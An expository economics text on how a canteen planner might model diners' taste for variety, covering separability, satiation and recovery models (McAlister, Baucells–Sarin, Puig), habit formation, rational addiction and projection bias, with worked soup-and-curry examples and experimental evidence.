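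People may also misjudge the odds. *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion* (Rohde and Yu, 2022) shows that someone who adds up utilities day by day can still prefer the mixed ticket if they give the better total less weight than its probability. If the diner treats the 50% chance of 20 as a 40% chance, that ticket is worth only 17.6.

The solution is to use two dishes that the diner likes equally on each date. If the days don't interact, every sequence then has the same total value, so neither caution nor misjudged odds can create a preference.

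A diner's preferences can also violate separability without any lotteries. This happens if the diner prefers soup then curry (AB) to soup twice (AA), and also prefers curry then soup (BA) to curry twice (BB). In a separable sum, the first preference requires curry to be worth more than soup on the second day, and the second requires it to be worth less. This test is easier to run than one with lotteries, but it misses boredom too weak to change which dish the diner prefers on the second day.

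### What experiments have found

The main experiments use money. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues studied 413 Danes chosen to represent the adult population (*Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion*, 2016). In one task, participants chose between lotteries that paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on another, and lotteries that paid either large amounts on both dates or small amounts on both.

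One such lottery gives an even chance of 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both, for an average total of 3,950. According to Andersen and colleagues' fitted model, a typical person would give up 1,522 kroner of that average to avoid the risk. Correlation aversion accounts for 612 kroner of this, and ordinary caution about each payment for the rest.

Rohde and Yu did not assume a particular utility function. They asked 256 students to value lotteries that paid €5 or €10 on each of two dates, and analysed the answers of 251. The students valued a lottery that paid different amounts on the two dates more highly than one that paid the same amount on both. The average gap was between 6% and 8% of the value of a lottery with independent payments, depending on the dates.

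Individuals differed widely. Depending on the comparison, between 34% and 38% were indifferent on at least two of three payment schedules, and between 12% and 17% preferred payments that moved together. Some of the indifference may come from the method, because the students chose from lists of amounts that rose in steps of about €1, roughly the size of the average gap.

The independent lottery has a 50% chance of producing equal payments and a 50% chance of producing opposite ones, so under expected utility its value must lie between those of the other two lotteries, even if the utility function is not separable. But most students' preferences between equal and independent payments did not match their preferences between independent and opposite ones. For example, they might prefer independent payments to equal ones without preferring opposite payments to independent ones. Replacing the separable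 sum with a different utility function would therefore not be enough to describe their preferences.

These results are evidence against the expected sum, but we learn little about variety from them. People don't get bored of receiving €10, and €10 is better than €5, so caution and misjudged odds could explain the preferences. Andersen and colleagues' model applies a curve to a discounted sum, so it ranks guaranteed sequences exactly as discounted utility does, and soup every day would still rank first for the diner.

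Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, argues that the same attitude, in the form of aversion to persistent risks, drives many results in asset pricing and climate policy. A canteen that wants to measure its diners' taste for variety at lunch should run the test with lunches.

### What can replace the sum

Frederick and colleagues distinguish two assumptions in discounted utility. The first is that the enjoyment of a day's consumption doesn't depend on what is consumed on other days. The second is that the value of a sequence is the discounted sum of each day's enjoyment, so how enjoyment is arranged over time matters only through discounting. Alternative models differ in which assumptions they drop.

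The planner still adds up daily utilities, but each one also depends on a state determined by what the diner has eaten before. The loss of 3 for repeating yesterday's dish is a simple example. In models of satiation, the state reflects consumption further back, and in models of habit, past consumption can increase the desire for more.

The planner can treat the week as one large bundle and value it by its total counts, using a formula such as 10√a + 8√b, where a and b are the numbers of soups and curries in the week. The CES function also values the week as one bundle if its quantities are weekly totals.

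**The pattern itself.** Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, propose that people want good experiences to improve over time and to be spread evenly. To write this down, let dₜ be how far total enjoyment by day t falls short of what an even spread would have given by then. The value of a sequence could be

total enjoyment + b·Σdₜ − c·Σ|dₜ|,

where b rewards saving good things for later and c penalises bunching them together. A planner could instead look at the pattern of dishes, and add a bonus for each change of dish.

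The table compares these methods with b = 0.25, c = 0.5 and no discounting, for a diner who had neither dish the day before. Values can be compared only within a row.

| Method | AAAA | AABB | ABAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate days | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| State: lose 3 for repeating yesterday's dish | 31 | 30 | 36 |
| Counts: 10√a + 8√b | 20 | 25.5 | 25.5 |
| Pattern of enjoyment | 40 | 33 | 34.5 |
| Pattern of dishes: gain 3 for each change | 40 | 39 | 45 |

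Counts, like any bundle, don't record order, so AABB and ABAB score the same. That is fine if the planner cares about a total, such as the week's intake of a nutrient, but not if the diner dislikes having the same dish twice in a row.

AAAA has the best pattern of enjoyment, since soup every day gives a constant 10. If the diner liked soup and curry equally, this method would give every sequence the same value. Wanting to spread pleasure evenly is therefore different from wanting variety.

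A bonus for changing dishes gives the same ranking as a penalty for repeating them. Every day after the first is either a change or a repeat, so the two rows always differ by 9. But a pattern can also include effects of later meals on earlier days, such as looking forward all week to Friday's curry. A state left by past meals can't represent these effects.

### Evidence about patterns

Loewenstein and Prelec asked 95 Harvard undergraduates about free dinners, and 86% preferred a fancy French restaurant to a local Greek one. Of these students, 80% wanted the French dinner in one month rather than two. But when the choice included a Greek dinner in the other month, 57% wanted the Greek dinner first.

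At least 37% of the students must have given both answers. In a weighted sum with the same utility function in both months, the first answer implies more weight on the earlier month and the second more weight on the later one. The same reversal occurred when dinner at home, which most people would have had anyway, replaced the Greek dinner. Simply drawing attention to the sequence seems to have changed what people wanted.

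The time between events also mattered. Loewenstein and Prelec asked 48 museum visitors to schedule one weekend with an unpleasant aunt and another with friends. When the choice was between the coming weekend and the one after it, 90% put the aunt first. When the second weekend was six months after the first, only 52% did.

Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, found that the preference for improvement also depends on the type of question. They asked 100 people waiting for possible jury duty to divide 30 films over eight years. About 55% spread the films roughly evenly, 26% saved more for later and 19% watched more at the start. Showing people an improving sequence next to a declining one may make improvement seem more important than when they build a sequence themselves. A planner who includes a preference for such a pattern in an objective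 could therefore be including an effect of how the question was asked.

### Axioms that allow for the past

A formula that fits some choices may still imply absurd ones. Axioms state what the formula requires of people's preferences, so researchers can test each requirement. Systems of axioms for non-separable preferences often keep a form of independence but apply it after adjusting for the past.

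Puig makes the adjustment using money, specifically the smallest payment that would persuade a diner to give up today's soup. Under his satiation axiom, this payment does not rise after a day with soup. Under his recovery axiom, it does not fall after a day without soup, and it never exceeds the payment the diner would have wanted at the beginning. Further conditions make satiation and recovery happen at constant proportional rates.

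Puig's indifference axiom turns a sequence of lunches into a sequence of payments. Suppose a diner would give up a first soup for £5, a second soup in a row for £3.50 and a first curry for £4. Under the axiom, the diner must value soup followed by soup the same as £5 followed by £3.50, and soup followed by curry the same as £5 followed by £4. The ordinary discounting axioms apply to the payments because Puig assumes that people don't get tired of money.

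Not all preferences meet these requirements. A diner who wants soup more after eating it violates the satiation axiom, and one who wants soup more than ever after a month without it violates the recovery axiom.

Puig's system deals with which item a person chooses, while the other main systems deal with how much they consume. Kareen Rozen's 2010 axioms for habits also rely on compensation. Suppose a person with a stronger habit receives some extra consumption that shrinks over time, as if to wean them off the habit. The axioms require them to rank plans as they would have with the weaker habit. In 2013, Ying He, James Dyer and John Butler covered both habits and satiation with a condition called shifted difference independence. Roughly, independence holds again once each day's consumption is measured from a level that depends on the past.

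Baucells and Zhao (2020), in *Everything in Moderation*, provide axioms for a model in which past consumption determines a satiation level. If that level is all that matters about the past, two different histories that produce the same level must lead to the same later choices. For example, a large meal yesterday and a moderate one this morning could be equivalent.

### More to measure, and edges that matter

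A canteen with 20 dishes can serve each diner 3.2 million different five-day sequences. Under separability, the planner needs only 20 utilities and a discount factor to value them all. Puig's model needs three numbers for each dish, or 60, plus the discount factor and a utility function for money.

Puig's method finds the three numbers by asking what payment the diner would accept to give up the dish when it is fresh, after eating it, and after a break. If the payments show that soup is worth 10 when fresh and 7 the next day, it keeps 70% of its value. The last question has to come before the diner has fully recovered, because any extra time after that would make recovery look slower than it is.

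The planner also needs to know what happened before the first day. With the penalty of 3 for repeats, ABAB and BABA are both worth 36 to a diner who starts fresh. If the diner had soup the day before, ABAB falls to 33 and BABA stays at 36. Baucells and Zhao identify the starting level of satiation and the rate at which satiation fades as among the hardest things to measure, and they offer a way to work out both from the amounts people choose to consume.

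Counts avoid the need for a starting state, but the planner has to choose a period to count over. If the planner applies the earlier formula to all eight days together, AAAABBBB and ABABABAB both score 36. If the planner scores each four-day half separately and adds the results, AAAABBBB still scores 36, but ABABABAB scores 51.

The end of the sequence also matters, because resting from a dish is worthwhile only if there is time to enjoy it again. Puig gives an example with three options worth 5, 4 and 3 when fresh, which could be soup, curry and salad. The best nine-day plan is soup, curry, salad, nothing, soup, curry, salad, curry, soup. The diner skips lunch on day four so that all three dishes can recover. If the plan went on forever, the diner would also skip day eight, but with only one day left it is better to eat. A canteen that repeated this nine-day plan would serve soup on day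 nine and again the next day.

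## Modelling satiation and recovery

A planner who models how past lunches affect today's enjoyment has to decide what the diner gets tired of and how quickly that fades. Eating a spicy dish might make the diner tired of that dish alone, or of all spicy food. Researchers have modelled both, and the choice between them affects which dish the diner should have next.

### Having had enough of an attribute

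Someone who has just drunk three colas may not want a fourth, even if they were all different brands. A 1978 model by Abel Jeuland did not capture this because it kept a separate stock of experience for each brand. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, instead kept a stock of each attribute, such as sweetness or caffeine. In one example, a Coke adds 9 units of caffeine, a Dr Pepper adds 7, and half the stock disappears each day. A person who drinks Coke on Monday and Tuesday and Dr Pepper on Wednesday has a caffeine stock of 9 after the first drink, 13.5 after the second and 13.75 after the third.

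For attribute j, let Iⱼ be the stock before the person consumes anything, xⱼ the amount in an item, and rⱼ the fraction of the stock that lasts until the next day. The next day's stock is rⱼ(Iⱼ + xⱼ). The person also has an ideal stock, Iⱼ*, and gives the attribute a weight wⱼ. The item's score is

−Σ wⱼ · (Iⱼ + xⱼ − Iⱼ*)²,

so the best item is the one that brings the stocks closest to their ideal levels.

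Suppose a diner cares only about spiciness, has an ideal stock of 7 units, and loses half the stock each day. Curry has 8 units and a mild soup has none. On the first day the diner chooses curry, which gives a stock of 8. By the second day the stock has fallen to 4. Another curry would raise it to 12, which is further from the ideal, so the diner has soup. On the third day the stock is 2 and curry is best again. The diner keeps alternating, but would choose curry every day if no stock carried over.

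If the canteen adds a medium curry with 3.5 units, the diner will soon order nothing else, because each portion replaces what fades overnight. In general, a dish that contained a fraction 1 − rⱼ of the ideal amount of each attribute j would end the alternation permanently. In McAlister's model, people seek variety only because no single item has the right combination of attributes.

Stocks also affect what people say they like. McAlister shows that a researcher who ignores stocks will underestimate a person's ideal by exactly the current stock. If the diner above answers a survey with a stock of 4, the ideal will appear to be 3 instead of 7, and a canteen that relied on the survey would make its food too mild.

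McAlister tested the model on 36 business students in late 1978. For 81 days they reported which of ten soft drinks they had drunk, and twice a week they ranked all ten. They also rated the drinks for carbonation, calories, sweetness, thirst-quenching ability and popularity. McAlister used the first 50 days to estimate each student's ideals and weights, and the last 30 to test the predictions.

The model predicted the later choices better than two versions of a model that used the same attributes but ignored past drinks. It also fitted the earlier rankings significantly better. It did both even though McAlister had arbitrarily set every retention factor to 1/2, because the estimation method could not determine them.

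This is good evidence that recent drinks affect choices, but weaker evidence that people tire of attributes, because McAlister did not compare the model with one that kept a stock for each brand. The model also left out taste and price, which the students mentioned as reasons for their choices, and counted sweetness from soft drinks but not from cake.

*Patterns of brand choice when consumers follow a dynamic satiation process* later compared McAlister's model with six simple statistical models of brand choice. The simple models predicted better, even on data generated from McAlister's model. They were also easier to estimate and could imitate the patterns that satiation produced. A model without satiation can therefore predict purchases well even if people do get satiated.

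Preferences may also shift abruptly rather than change gradually as stocks build up. *A Threshold Model for Discontinuous Preference Change and Satiation* (2013) assumes that preferences stay the same until satiation passes a certain level, and then shift. It reports large improvements in fit on data from a field experiment and from a panel of shoppers.

### Measuring enjoyment from the current level of satiation

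Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, proposed a simpler model with no attributes or ideal amounts. Each good has a satiation level y, and eating a quantity x gives utility

v(y + x) − v(y),

where v is a concave function. The good's satiation level at the start of the next period is γ(y + x), where γ is a number between 0 and 1.

*Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007), a working paper that adds habits to the model, uses slices of cake to show why utility should take this form. Eating two slices at once should be about as good as eating one now and another a few seconds later. But if v is the square root, a time-separable sum gives 1.41 for two slices at once and 2 for two eaten separately, however short the gap. In the satiation model, the first slice gives 1 and the second adds only 0.41 if hardly any satiation has faded,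 so the total is 1.41, the same as for two slices at once.

Suppose someone eats one portion of soup (A) or curry (B) for lunch each day. The two are equally good and have separate satiation levels, which both start at zero. Let v be the square root function and γ be 0.5, with no discounting.

| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 2.41 |
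| AABB | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 3.04 |
| ABAB | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 3.24 |

If the diner continues for long enough, the satiation levels settle down. A dish eaten every n days has a level of γⁿ/(1 − γⁿ) just before each portion, so the utility per day from rotating n equally good dishes is

√(1/(1 − γⁿ)) − √(γⁿ/(1 − γⁿ)).

This gives a utility of 0.41 for one dish, 0.58 for two, 0.69 for three and 0.77 for four. Going from one dish to two raises utility by 39%, and the next three doublings raise it by 34%, 21% and 6%. Utility can never exceed 1. Love of variety therefore diminishes in this model, even though every dish is equally good and nobody tires of the menu as a whole.

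Most of the gain comes from having a second dish, not from changing dishes every day. A diner who repeats AABB indefinitely gets 0.57 a day, compared with 0.58 from strict alternation. Even four days of soup followed by four days of curry gives 0.55.

If the diner can choose portion sizes, satiation also affects how much to eat and when. Baucells and Sarin show that the best plan for a single good, without discounting, has larger portions on the first and last days and equal portions in between. With four portions of soup to spread over four days, the diner above should have about 0.9, 0.45, 0.45 and 2.2. The first portion is large because the diner is not yet satiated, and the last is large because it can't reduce the enjoyment of a later one. The total rises only slightly, from 2.41 to 2.46.

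### Separate rates of satiation and recovery

Puig objects that earlier models tie satiation to recovery. In Baucells and Sarin's model, for instance, the parameter γ affects both how satiated a diner is the day after eating a dish and how long the effect lasts. But a person might tire of oysters quickly and take a long time to want them again, while tiring of chocolate slowly and recovering faster.

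Puig's model therefore gives each item its own rate for each process. If item a is worth u₀(a) when fresh, its utility in period t is ψₜ(a) · u₀(a), where ψ₀(a) = 1 and

- ψₜ(a) = λₐ · ψₜ₋₁(a) if the person chose a in period t − 1
- ψₜ(a) = min{1, ψₜ₋₁(a)/βₐ} if they did not.

Both λₐ and βₐ are greater than 0 and at most 1. A low λ means the person tires of the item quickly, and a low β means they recover quickly. If λ is 0.5, an item with β = 0.5 regains its full value after one day's rest, while one with β = 0.9 takes seven days.

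The next table gives a dish's value after the diner has eaten one portion, as a percentage of its value when fresh. The Baucells–Sarin figures use the square root and γ = 0.5, and Puig's use λ = 0.42 and β = 0.75, the rates from his nine-day example.

| Days since the portion | Baucells–Sarin | Puig |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% |
| 2 | 62% | 56% |
| 3 | 71% | 75% |
| 4 | 78% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 84% | 100% |

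Enjoyment returns more and more slowly in Baucells and Sarin's model, but faster and faster in Puig's until recovery is complete. Enjoyment ratings after gaps of different lengths could show which model is more accurate.

The models also differ in how much value a dish keeps when someone eats it repeatedly. A Baucells–Sarin diner who has soup every day still gets 41% of its fresh value. For Puig's diner, the value falls to 42%, then 18%, then 7%, and approaches zero.

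### What sets the length of a cycle

Under Puig's formula, a rotation can also have too few dishes for them to keep their value. If a diner rotates n dishes without a break, and none recovers fully between portions, each dish's value is multiplied by λ/βⁿ⁻¹ every round. With three dishes and the rates above, the factor is 0.75, so each round is worth a quarter less than the one before. A dish keeps its value only if the diner goes at least ln λ/ln β days without it between portions, which is slightly more than three days here.

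This explains why Puig's diner skips lunch after soup, curry and salad. The empty day gives each dish three days' rest, which is almost enough for it to recover. If the diner repeated this four-day pattern forever, as Puig suggests, the dishes would lose 0.4% of their value in each round, so an extra day off would eventually be worthwhile.

The diner would welcome a new dish on the empty day, even one they liked much less than the other three, because it would only have to be better than nothing. Puig also describes a version in which skipping a meal has its own value. Suppose that value is 4, soup is worth 10 when fresh, and λ is 0.5. After two days of soup, a third portion is worth only 2.5, so the diner would rather eat nothing.

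In the Baucells–Sarin model with square-root utility, a diner never benefits from an empty day. If a diner who has soup every day skips one portion, they lose 0.41 in enjoyment that day and gain only 0.18 in total from enjoying all later soups more. Curry served that day instead has to make up only the difference of 0.23, so it should enter the plan if a fresh portion is worth more than 23% of a fresh portion of soup.

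Alternating soup and curry daily beats having soup every day if curry is worth at least 44% as much as soup. If curry is worth only about that much, though, a plan with fewer curries is better still, so the diner should have curry only rarely.

### Planners and short-sighted choosers

A short-sighted diner considers only today's enjoyment, so they don't order curry until they would enjoy it more than another soup. In the Baucells–Sarin example, the value of soup never falls below 41% of its fresh value. A diner who values curry at less than 41% of fresh soup will therefore never order it, even though a planner would include it at anything above 23%.

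The table compares the two diners after their choices have settled into a cycle. The planner's column gives the best plan among those that have curry at regular intervals or never.

| Value of fresh curry (soup = 1) | Short-sighted diner | Utility per day | Planner | Utility per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | soup every day | 0.414 | soup every day | 0.414 |
| 0.4 | soup every day | 0.414 | four soups, then a curry | 0.435 |
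| 0.5 | five soups, then a curry | 0.449 | three soups, then a curry | 0.453 |
| 1 | alternates | 0.577 | alternates | 0.577 |

Planning makes no difference when the dishes are equally good, and adds at most about 5% in these cases. Baucells and Sarin give a similar ten-day example, with a second good that never satiates and a weak habit. A consumer who chooses one day at a time picks the favourite every day, for a total utility of 3.91. The best plan gives 4.16, and alternating until the last day gives 4.12. On the second day of the best plan, the consumer accepts 0.29 from the other good instead of 0.42 from the favourite, which raises the value of the favourite on the third day from 0.39 to 0.54.

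Planning matters more under Puig's formula. In his nine-day example, a short-sighted diner would repeat soup, curry and salad without a rest, and the three rounds would be worth 12, 9 and 6.7 before discounting. With Puig's discount factor of 0.95, this plan is worth 23.6 in total, compared with 25.7 for the best plan. The gap would widen over a longer plan because the short-sighted diner's enjoyment would keep falling.

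A consumer who plans ahead might also start alternating between products sooner. Jiménez-Martín and Ladron-de-Guevara Martinez (2008), in *Hybrid Consumption Paths in the Attribute Space*, model such a consumer using stocks of attributes like those in McAlister's model. In their simulations, people at first want more of an unfamiliar attribute and only later tire of it. Forward-looking consumers try the second product one period earlier than short-sighted ones, but both end up alternating. If two products have very similar attributes, even a forward-looking consumer may settle on one of them permanently.

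People who plan ahead can also choose badly because they underestimate how satiated they will become. Baucells and Sarin imagine a shopper who divides a budget of 100 between a good that satiates and one that doesn't, for use over ten days. A shopper who predicts satiation correctly spends about 25 on the first good and gets a utility of 18.2. A shopper who expects their satiation to stay at its current level spends 50 on it, expects a utility of 22.4, and gets 17.0. The example also includes weak habit formation.

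A seller could make a short-sighted diner follow a planner's cycle. In one of Puig's applications, a monopolist knows how much the customer values each product today and can change every price daily. The monopolist prices the planned product slightly below its value to the customer and every other product slightly above, so the customer always buys the planned one. Because the monopolist collects nearly all the value of these purchases, it chooses the cycle that maximizes that value. The customer gets a better sequence of lunches but keeps almost none of the benefit.

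### Rotation without novelty

The best plan in these models can be a fixed rotation of the same goods. Baucells and Sarin find that if three goods are equally attractive and habits are very weak, the best sequence is A, B, C, A, B, C and so on.

A new dish has an advantage only because the diner isn't tired of it. Its satiation level starts at zero, but an old dish's level falls close to zero after a long enough rest. In the square-root example, a diner who rotates ten familiar dishes gets 97% of the utility that an endless supply of equally good new dishes would give.

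Puig assumes that people already know all the options, so they learn nothing from trying something else. He also applies the same formula to antibiotics. A drug's utility is the bacteria's sensitivity to it, which falls when a doctor prescribes the drug and recovers during treatment with others. The best treatment plan alternates between drugs for the same reason that the diner alternates between dishes, although no one wants variety in antibiotics for its own sake.

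Someone who varies their lunch for stimulation might find a rotation dull once they can predict it, even if a satiation model fits their past purchases well.

### When lunches are far apart

Variety also loses its value in these models if the diner has enough time to recover between lunches. *Satiation in Discounted Utility* notes that when consumption occasions are far enough apart that no satiation carries over, the model becomes ordinary discounted utility. The diner then does best by choosing the favourite every time.

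How far apart consumption must be for satiation to fade depends on the product. *Product and Price Competition with Satiation Effects* makes this point about shoppers, who tire of a product when they buy too much of it too quickly. Baucells and Sarin expect γ to be high for films and holidays even when the gaps between them are long. They also suggest adjusting γ for the length of a period, so that a γ of 0.5 for one day becomes 0.5⁷, or about 0.008, for a week.

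The next table applies this to a diner who likes soup and curry equally. Utility is per lunch, not per day.

| Days from one lunch to the next | Soup every time | Alternating soup and curry | Gain from alternating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 8% |
| 14 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.8% |

Under Puig's formula, variety has no value once meals are far enough apart. With λ = 0.42 and β = 0.75, a diner's taste for a dish recovers fully after four days without it, so a diner who comes to the canteen every fifth day should always order the same thing.

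A planner therefore needs to know how often each person eats at the canteen, as well as what they like. Suppose two people think curry is 80% as good as soup, and satiation fades by half each day. The one who comes every day would gain about 25% by alternating instead of always having soup, while the one who comes once a week should have soup every time.

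## Adding habits, which favour repetition

In the satiation models, a diner who goes without soup loses only that day's enjoyment of it. But people also get used to things, so someone who has had soup every day for a year may be annoyed to find it off the menu, even if they had stopped enjoying it much. Economists call this habit formation. Unlike satiation, it gives the diner a reason to repeat a dish.

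### Wanting more while enjoying it less

The usual formula compares consumption x with a habit level r, a moving average of past consumption. Utility is v(x − r), where v is concave, and the habit level follows

rₜ₊₁ = α·xₜ + (1 − α)·rₜ.

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a high value means that the person adapts quickly.

Suppose v is the square root function. A diner with no habit gets 1.41 from two portions of soup, and a third would add 0.32. If the habit level is 1, two portions give only 1.00, but a third would add 0.41. Having eaten soup before therefore reduces the diner's enjoyment of two portions but increases the benefit of a third.

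Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, point out that the rise in marginal utility and the loss of enjoyment are separate effects. Only the first is essential to a habit, though most habits and most models of them include both. The formula v(x − r) can't describe a person who enjoys opera more with experience, because a higher r always lowers utility.

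### From habits to addiction

James Duesenberry discussed habits in 1949, and Pollak formalised them in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970). Pollak's consumers respond to their existing habits but ignore how today's consumption will affect tomorrow's tastes. In 1973, Ryder and Heal studied consumers who do consider this effect. Such a consumer may not eat more soup after a day of soup, because each portion also makes later ones less enjoyable. If they do eat more, their preferences show adjacent complementarity, a term Ryder and Heal introduced.

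Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, made this the definition of a potential addiction: consuming more now leads the person to consume more later. In their model, past consumption builds up a stock S that fades at a rate d, and the person discounts the future at a rate i. Near a steady level of consumption c, adjacent complementarity requires

(i + 2d)·U_cS > −U_SS.

Here U_cS is the amount by which the stock raises the marginal utility of consumption. U_SS is negative and measures how quickly the marginal effect of the stock worsens as the stock grows. So a rise in marginal utility is enough by itself only for someone who ignores the future completely, since i is then infinite.

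If the complementarity is strong enough, the steady level becomes a tipping point. A person who starts below it gives up the good, and one who starts above it consumes more and more, at least for a while. Becker and Murphy used this to explain why many people don't smoke at all and few smoke only a little.

### Combining habits with satiation

Baucells and Sarin put both processes into one model. Utility in period t is

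v(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ) − v(yₜ),

where y is the satiation level. The habit level changes as before, and the satiation level follows

yₜ₊₁ = γ·(yₜ + xₜ − rₜ).

Only consumption above the habit level adds to satiation. With r starting at zero, setting α to 0 gives the satiation model, setting γ to 0 gives the habit model, and setting both to 0 gives ordinary discounted utility.

To compare the four, suppose a diner with no history eats one portion of soup on Monday. Let α and γ be 0.5 where they apply. Baucells and Sarin's examples use √x for gains and −2.25·√|x| for losses, so falling short of a habit lowers utility more than exceeding it by the same amount raises it. The table gives Tuesday's utility.

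| Model | No soup | One portion | Two portions | Gain from one portion rather than none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted utility | 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Habit only | −1.59 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Satiation only | 0 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Both | −0.71 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 |

The last column determines what the diner orders. If a first portion of curry would add 1, the habit-only diner has soup again and the satiation-only diner switches to curry. The other two are indifferent. With both processes, the gain from a portion is v(1 + y − r) − v(y − r), so satiation and habit cancel out when they are equal. The diner with both would order on Tuesday like someone unaffected by the past, but would enjoy the second soup less than a third as much as the first.

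### The practised consumer

If the diner with both processes keeps having one portion a day, the habit gradually takes over.

| Day | Habit level | Satiation level | Enjoyment | Gain over going without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 2.30 |
| Long run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |

Satiation eventually disappears because the usual portion no longer exceeds the habit level. Without a habit, satiation would have risen to 1. Someone used to the food can also eat more before tiring of it. After two portions in one day, their satiation level the next day is 0.5, compared with 1 for a newcomer. Baucells and Sarin give the example of a person used to classical music who can listen to it all day.

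But the practised diner isn't enjoying the soup either. Their enjoyment is zero, which is neutral, yet they would give up more than twice as much as a newcomer to avoid missing lunch.

Missing the usual soup creates a craving, which the model represents as a negative satiation level. On the first day without soup, the regular diner loses 2.25 units of utility and the satiation level y falls to −0.5. The next portion then gives 1.59 units, more than the diner's first-ever portion did.

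Someone could use this to make one occasion as good as possible. In one of Baucells and Sarin's examples, a person has 100 units to consume, with α = 0.3 and γ = 0.5. Saving everything for the last period gives a peak utility of 10. Consuming 26 units five periods earlier and the other 74 at the end, with nothing in between, raises the peak to 12, but the abstinence is so unpleasant that total utility falls from 10 to about 6.4.

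### Rising portions and settled favourites

Habits make it worthwhile to start small. If a diner with habits but no satiation has four portions to spread over four days, and α is 0.5, the best plan is to eat about 0.25, 0.51, 1.01 and 2.22 portions. This gives a total utility of 3.20, compared with 2.56 for one portion a day. Loewenstein and colleagues add that a person who already has a strong habit may do better to cut down first.

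Under certain conditions on v, the quantity consumed in the best plan of the combined model also rises over time, except perhaps after the first period. Baucells and Sarin give an example with two equally good items, where the person can have only one at a time. With 100 units to spread over ten periods, α = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the best plan alternates between the items while the quantity rises from 3.8 to 19.3. Similarly, a person might spend more on restaurants every year but keep changing the cuisine.

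With fixed portions, the person may start by varying their choices and then settle down. In the earlier ten-day example with a favourite (A) and another good that creates neither satiation nor habit (B), the best plans are:

- **Habit only:** AAAAAAAAAA
- **Satiation only:** ABABABABAA
- **Both:** ABABABAAAA

The satiation-only diner also finishes with two As, so part of the settling happens only because the plan ends. But the combined plan settles two days sooner.

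With three equally good items and γ = 0.2, the best plan rotates all three if α is 0.01 or less. At α = 0.05 it alternates between any two and leaves out the third. At α = 0.1 or more it repeats one item. Two people with identical tastes could therefore have different favourites for life because of an arbitrary first choice, and a survey would make their tastes look different.

### Expecting tomorrow's tastes to match today's

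These plans require people to predict how their tastes will change. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that people usually get the direction right but underestimate the size of the change, which they call projection bias. If s is a person's future state and s′ their present one, the utility they predict from consuming c is

(1 − b)·u(c, s) + b·u(c, s′),

where b is 0 for an accurate forecaster and 1 for someone who expects no change.

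They illustrate this with a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The table shows how many picked an unhealthy one.

| | Will be hungry next week | Will be full next week |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

People allowed for their future hunger, but their present hunger also affected a snack they wouldn't eat for a week.

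Projection bias can produce too much variety or too little. Suppose a diner who has recently had neither soup nor curry will have soup for lunch on Monday, and on Sunday orders Tuesday's lunch. The diner has habits but no satiation, and finds fresh curry 1.5 times as good as fresh soup. By Tuesday, soup will be worth 2.30, as in the first table, so soup is the better order. But if b is 1, the diner values Tuesday's soup at only 1 on Sunday and orders curry, which is too much variety.

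Another diner has satiation but no habits, and finds curry 0.75 times as good as soup. By Tuesday soup will be worth only 0.52, but on Sunday this diner values it at 1 and orders it again. A person who doesn't foresee satiation can therefore plan too little variety, though in these examples this happens only if b is above about 0.5. Failing to foresee a habit leads to planning too much variety, but only if b is above about 0.6.

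Baucells and Sarin (2010), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habit Formation*, use projection bias to explain why people prefer variety in advance but stay with the same good when they consume it. The bias can also keep someone in a habit they would be better off breaking. For a regular soup eater with no satiation and an α of 0.5, the first day without soup lowers utility by 2.25 and the third by half as much. A soup eater who expects every day to be as bad as the first may never try to switch.

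Sellers can profit from such mistakes. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, finds that a seller's best contract for customers who don't foresee their habits has a fixed fee, a price below cost for the first units, and a price above marginal cost after that.

### Evidence that habits matter

Purchase data alone can't distinguish a habit from a lasting taste, which also makes inertia in brand data hard to interpret. A better test is to reduce consumption for a while and see what happens once the reason for the reduction is gone. If only lasting tastes matter, consumption should return to normal immediately. If satiation matters, it should rebound above normal because the person has had a break. If habit matters, it should stay low because the habit has weakened.

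Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran such a test with about 2,000 American adults. For three weeks, they paid a randomly chosen group of participants $2.50 for every hour cut from their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube on their phones. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. People who volunteered early in the pandemic may not be typical, but because the payments were assigned at random, habit explains the lasting drop much better than lasting differences in taste do.

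The participants also knew about the payments three weeks in advance. A person who took full account of their habit would have started cutting down early to make the paid period easier. Allcott and colleagues estimate that the response was 12% of what their model predicts for such a person, and may have been zero. Yet participants correctly predicted that their use would stay lower afterwards, so they seem to have known about the habit but not acted on it.

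A similar result about exercise has not held up. Acland and Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, reported that people kept going to the gym more often after payments for attendance ended. A later *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* found errors in the reported estimates, and the corrected estimates do not confirm that a habit formed.

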